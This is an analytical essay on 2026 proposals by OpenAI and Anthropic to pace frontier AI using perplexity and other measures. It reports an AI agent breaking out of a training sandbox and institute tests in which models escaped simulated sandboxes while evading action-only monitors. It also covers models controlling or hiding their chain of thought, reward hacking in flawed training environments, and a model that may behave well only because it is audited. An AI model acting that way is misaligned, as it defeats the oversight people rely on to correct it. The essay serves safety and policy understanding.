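On 6 September, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the essay "An Alien Mind". According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI*, he worried that "no one is prepared for the consequences" if machine intelligence keeps rising this quickly. He thought AI would soon be able to improve itself without human help, which researchers call *recursive self-improvement*. Developers could slow down or learn to steer AI more closely, and he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common until labs agreed on shared "safety bars".

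Brundage had reached a similar verdict in 2024, but he was leaving OpenAI, whereas Pachocki was still in charge of its research when he reached his. According to a summary by Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki based his forecast of recursive self-improvement within a few years on OpenAI's internal results. He said OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary. But he thought one company couldn't solve the problem alone, so someone would have to enforce the labs' commitments and countries would have to coordinate.

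On the day the essay appeared, OpenAI also reported that its AI agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). The figure shows that the company was automating its own work while its chief scientist called for caution, though it doesn't measure how useful the agents' work was.

In September, an AI agent broke out of a training sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to contain it, and OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's later remark that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The pause is good evidence that a leading lab can stop without waiting for its rivals. But OpenAI was reacting to an incident, while Pachocki wanted labs to stop at agreed points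 before anything went wrong.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published about a week after "An Alien Mind", Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He had long argued that a careful company could compete on safety and still succeed commercially. Over the previous few months he had become convinced that spending more on prevention was not enough, partly because AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer. He wanted capabilities to grow more slowly so that prevention could keep up, and he expected progress to seem fast even then. His company had said in February that it could not commit to pausing alone, and a shared slowdown would remove its main reason for refusing.

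Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, but not everyone trusted Amodei. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. His objection to self-regulation holds even if Amodei is entirely sincere, but it concerns who should apply a limit, and a government regulator would also need something to measure.

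### What perplexity measures

Amodei's call left open how to measure the pace of development, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) ("OpenAI wants to measure AI's pace by perplexity") observes. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that labs compare their models by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text it did not see in training.

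Models read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each point a model gives every possible next token a probability. If q is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln q, which is small when the model was confident and right. Researchers average this over a long text of n tokens and then convert the average into perplexity:

loss = −(ln q₁ + ln q₂ + … + ln qₙ) / n

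perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 50% at one position and 10% at the next. The two losses are 0.69 and 2.30, the average is 1.50, and the perplexity is about 4.5. This average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice between 4.5 equally likely tokens. Any fall in loss of 0.1 cuts perplexity by about 10%. For example, a fall from 1.9 to 1.8 lowers perplexity from about 6.7 to 6.05.

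Pachocki bases his case for the measure on the link between prediction and compression. A program that predicts a text well can also store it in less space, because it only has to record where its predictions were wrong. He argues that most modern AI methods harness intelligence that comes from training a good compressor on a very large amount of data. The idea is plausible because text contains many kinds of problems. For example, a model can better predict the last line of a proof if it can follow the proof.

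The measure also has practical advantages. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curve, exposing three generations of powerful internal models"), an article from a Chinese technology publication, lists several that Pachocki gave. Perplexity summarises a wide range of abilities in one number, and it doesn't lose its usefulness over time as benchmarks do. It might give early warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the training stage in which dangerous behaviour may emerge.

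### OpenAI's curve and the proposed limits

OpenAI reported log-perplexity, another name for the loss, on a private dataset of its own source code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761. A model that OpenAI had not released by November scored 0.732. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1 across these models, and the typical probability they gave the correct token rose from 37% to 48%.

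Large changes in ability came with a gain of only 11 percentage points. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, recounts that GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and that lower losses later brought expert-level cybersecurity and then results on open mathematics problems. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) adds that the groundbreaking mathematics began with a model at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68, but nobody knows what they will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on this axis.

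OpenAI's pretraining progress was very uneven. GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 but was hardly better at prediction, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), an article in Mowshowitz's newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase. Most of OpenAI's gains between 2023 and late 2025 therefore came from later stages of training, especially teaching models to reason. Pretraining started to improve again with GPT-5.3, and prediction loss then fell steeply.

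The recent fall in loss gives a rough idea of how soon a limit could matter. If GPT-5.2 had a loss of about 0.9 at the end of 2025, the loss fell by about 0.17 in 11 months, or 0.015 a month. At that pace, OpenAI's models would reach 0.70 around the end of January 2027 and 0.68 in early March. Pachocki thought an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining was conceivable as soon as 2027.

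Under Pachocki's plan, labs would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" and promise not to cross them until they understood what their models were doing and had better tools for watching them, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors. These programs look for signs of bad behaviour in the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Labs would also agree on common tests and on ways to check one another's safety claims. Pachocki did not say where to put the first limit or when it should take effect. If the extrapolation above holds, OpenAI would reach a limit of 0.70 within about two months, which leaves little time to negotiate one.

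The plan had influential supporters. Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while and linked it to a White House accord in which labs agreed to develop safety standards. Cotra, a researcher at METR, called perplexity a natural measure to set limits on and hoped other companies would publish their perplexity too.

The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artifact of the measurements, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little test data. Anthropic's curve, which comes from different data, also steepened in 2026, so the acceleration is probably real.

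Another concern is the *tokenizer*, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and it isn't clear that the curve corrects for this. Suppose an old tokenizer cuts a file into 1,000 tokens and a model has an average loss of 0.90 per token, for a total of 900. If a new tokenizer cuts the same file into 900 longer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well has an average loss of 1.00 per token. Without a correction, this increase could have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

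Comparing labs is harder still because each measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so a loss of 0.25 at Anthropic and 0.75 at OpenAI could describe equally good models. A common limit would require a shared test text that none of the labs had trained on. OpenAI's own test text is its source code, which it is unlikely to give to competitors. Mowshowitz thinks it acceptable to begin by tracking each lab's progress against its own earlier models. The limit could then be a percentage improvement, but the labs would start from different levels, so the same percentage would allow some to build stronger models than others.

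### The two principles of 30 November

Eight days after Pachocki's essay, Altman and Brockman stated the idea as company policy in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that AI should empower people and leave them in control, and that this was a reason both to keep building it and to limit it. They would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control, and they thought every frontier lab should make the same commitment.

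Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes their two principles. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is that a lab should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. OpenAI suggested perplexity as the measure, calling it the "closest approximation of model IQ".

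They thought the first threshold should depend on *monitorability*, which is how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. This is a sensible place to start because most other safeguards rely on it. A lab that can't see what its model is doing can't tell whether training worked or whether the model only behaves well during tests.

But the statement gives no number or date for the first limit. It also doesn't say who would check that labs kept to the rules, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. An engineering assessment would specify both the threshold and who judges whether it has been met. Altman and Brockman say society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. That is a good reason for a company not to choose the final limit, but OpenAI could still propose a provisional one for itself.

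Downes, who writes about education and technology, called the statement a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This criticism is right about the statement's immediate effect, since a limit with no number can't stop anyone, but it is too harsh on the second principle, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. If labs adopted that principle, an unclear result would count against going further, as it did when Anthropic activated its stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

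The two principles are also hard to combine with the yardstick, because OpenAI wants to limit AI "relative to people" and the perplexity scale doesn't show where human ability falls. Testing how well programmers guess the next token in OpenAI's source code might not solve this, since a programmer who did badly might still be much better than the model at designing software. The labs would have to decide what a given loss means in human terms, the same problem forecasters face when they choose a threshold for AGI.

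### Models with similar loss and different ability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed Pachocki's disclosure and published Anthropic's own losses in return. He agreed that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and he called loss an excellent research tool because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be. But he argued that using it as the basis for a limit had three drawbacks.

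One drawback of using loss is that it doesn't reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning. The table gives figures that 机器之心 took from Kaplan's charts, with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Losses are comparable only between models from the same company.

| Model | Loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
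| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased Anthropic model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

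GPT-4o and o3 are almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scores 22 points higher because OpenAI trained it to reason. A limit set at a loss of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually sets "a lower bound" on its abilities but not an upper bound.

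The distinction matters because a cap on ability requires an upper bound on how capable a model is. A low loss can show that a model is strong enough to need better safeguards, but a high loss can't show that it is weak enough to do without them, so a limit on loss alone would miss some of the models it was meant to cover. Pachocki had asked for limits based on both perplexity and other measurements, so he and Kaplan agree that one number isn't enough, but they disagree about how much the other measurements should count.

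Loss also doesn't translate into ability at a fixed rate. METR found on 24 November that OpenAI's loss had been falling about four to ten times as fast since early 2026, while scores on the capabilities index had not sped up nearly as much. The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in Anthropic's models. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 4.7 points. Between Fable 5.2 and the unreleased model, the loss fell by 0.012, six times as far, and the score rose by 6.9. Even allowing for rounding, equal steps in loss bring very unequal gains, so labs couldn't space their limits evenly along the curve and assume each step carried a similar risk.

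The curve shows how far the companies' internal models are ahead of their public ones. Anthropic's unreleased November model scores 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, which is about half a year of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured on its own version of the index. A limit that applied only at release would not cover that gap.

### Making a loss look worse

A limit on loss would also give labs a reason to report a high loss. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. 机器之心 describes several ways Kaplan thought a developer could do this. It could change how the size of the training adjustments shrinks towards the end of pretraining, or train the model on objectives besides predicting the next token. It could let the format of the test text drift away from that of the training data. It could also switch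 to text diffusion, a different method of generating text, for which the usual loss would not describe the model well.

None of these changes has to weaken the finished model, and customers don't pay for a low loss. Developers could stay under the limit without deliberately cheating, by choosing a training method that kept them there over others that worked equally well. By contrast, to lower its score on a capabilities index, a lab would have to sell a worse product or misreport its results, and auditors would have a better chance of catching that.

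Kaplan is right that loss is easier to manipulate, but a capabilities index can be manipulated too. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed that a score can depend heavily on how much reasoning the testers allow. A lab could therefore understate its model's capabilities by truthfully reporting results at a low reasoning setting. An outside evaluator who chose the settings would solve much of this problem, and could also choose the text for measuring loss.

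There is also a mathematical reason for caution. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, researchers at Google DeepMind, showed that the more accurate of two models can have the worse perplexity, because the measure mixes accuracy with confidence. They considered a model that answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy a and always gives its chosen answer the same probability c:

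loss = −a × ln c − (1 − a) × ln(1 − c)

A model that is right 80% of the time and 80% confident has a loss of 0.50. One that is right 85% of the time but 99% confident has a loss of 0.70, because each confident mistake adds heavily to the loss. An evaluator using perplexity alone would choose the less accurate model. At 99% confidence, the second model would need to be right about 89% of the time to match the first model's loss.

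Under a pacing limit, a developer could benefit from an overconfident model, because its high loss would make it appear weaker than it was. An evaluator could correct for this in many cases by rescaling the model's confidence before measuring its loss. If the second model's confidence were lowered to 85%, its loss would fall to 0.42, and it would again rank above the first.

Veličković and colleagues also proved that a model can make a mistake with almost no effect on its perplexity. They studied copying strings of zeros and ones. For a wide class of Transformers, if a model can copy one kind of string with certainty at any length, it must copy some other strings wrongly while its loss on them approaches zero. They tested a string of zeros against the same string ending in a one. If a model is certain of the first 999 digits but gives the correct final digit a probability of only one in a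 thousand, its loss on that digit is 6.9, but its average loss over all 1,000 digits is 0.007. The researchers saw the same pattern in a small model they trained and, less clearly, in Google's Gemma 3.

This means a model could gain or lose a rare but important ability with hardly any change in its average loss, so a threshold on perplexity can't replace tests for specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons. The broad trend still holds, because the fall in OpenAI's loss during 2026 is far too large to come from a few unusual strings.

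### Whether to limit pretraining or reinforcement learning

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining could make AI less safe. Labs would probably respond by giving smaller pretrained models much more reinforcement learning, and they might even move some next-token prediction into that stage. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks that models practise on. If the scoring in one of them is flawed, heavy training can teach a model to pursue the score instead of what its developers wanted. Kaplan connects some recently reported incidents to faulty environments.

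He offered evidence from four models that Anthropic had given the same training after pretraining. An automated audit scored each model for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. The models with stronger pretraining behaved better, which would make sense if they drew more general lessons from alignment training.

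The evidence comes from only four models from one company, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved well because it was being audited. In that case, the result would be a reason to worry about strong pretraining.

Research on monitorability further supports Pachocki. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often evaded a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute concluded that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

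Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that a model's ability to reason without writing anything down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. Pachocki had made the related point in his essay that writing out a chain of thought doesn't lower a model's perplexity. Perplexity seems to reflect what a model can work out silently, which a monitor can't read.

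These findings answer part of Kaplan's criticism. The first limit is meant to stop labs from building models they can't monitor. If silent reasoning grows as loss falls, loss is a fairly direct measure of that danger, even though limiting it is a poor way to cap everything a model can do. Reinforcement learning's effect on overall ability then matters less. A lab could also anticipate the danger before the later stages of training began. However, a close relationship among existing models may not hold for models trained differently, particularly if developers start to train with the limit in mind. A model that can reason silently also isn't necessarily hiding something.

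Kaplan accepts that the problem is real. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was somewhat harder to read, and Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought on request. He replies that monitoring models will improve along with the models they watch, so capping pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning uncapped is the greater risk. This is only partly reassuring, because a better monitor can learn more from the evidence it has but still can't read reasoning that a model never writes down. The UK institute's sandbox tests suggest that actions alone often reveal too little.

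### Several measures in place of one

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three kinds of measurement. Labs would track a capabilities index after all training, so that gains from reinforcement learning counted. They would test directly whether a model could evade monitors. They would also measure how much AI speeds up AI research and how much of that research still involves people.

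Each addition covers something that loss does not measure, but the last would be hard to turn into a limit. Even METR's long assessment of Anthropic left a wide range of plausible speed-ups. The human share of research is no easier to define, since a person who approves a hundred experiments a day is involved in some sense but may not be overseeing much. Lorica (2026) nevertheless argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the amount of development work done by AI, and progress in monitoring that work, are at least as important as the usual scores. These two measures relate more directly to the danger that Pachocki and Amodei described, so rough estimates of them may be more useful than precise figures for something else.

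Labs that use several measures also need a rule for combining them. If crossing any one limit required a pause, a developer couldn't offset a bad result on monitoring with a good one on loss. If a panel weighed the measures together, it could allow for errors in each, but the developer would have more to dispute.

Anthropic and OpenAI seem to agree that the computing power used in training is no longer an adequate measure. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, often far fewer. Laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ operations to identify frontier models, so a regulator relying on that number could miss some of the most capable ones. Anthropic has asked since June for a threshold ten times lower. Kaplan attributes the change to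 better algorithms and thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶. Computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but labs now spend much of it on experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

Whatever the labs measure, outsiders need access to unreleased models, which are the ones most likely to speed up AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to *embedded evaluators*, the independent auditors with employee-like access that Amodei wants the law to require. These evaluators could test unreleased models. They would provide the independent judge that Altman and Brockman's statement lacks, provided that somebody has to act on their findings.

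Amodei has also proposed a waiting period. After training a model that advanced the frontier, a lab would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research, which would give evaluators time to examine it. This rule would be easier to adopt than a limit on loss, because labs would not have to agree on a scale of ability. But it would delay the feedback loop only by the length of the waiting period, and someone would still have to decide which models advanced the frontier.

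On 30 November Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and put more effort into alignment and protecting its model weights. At a rate of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points, less than a quarter of the gap between Anthropic's best public model and the one it was already using internally.
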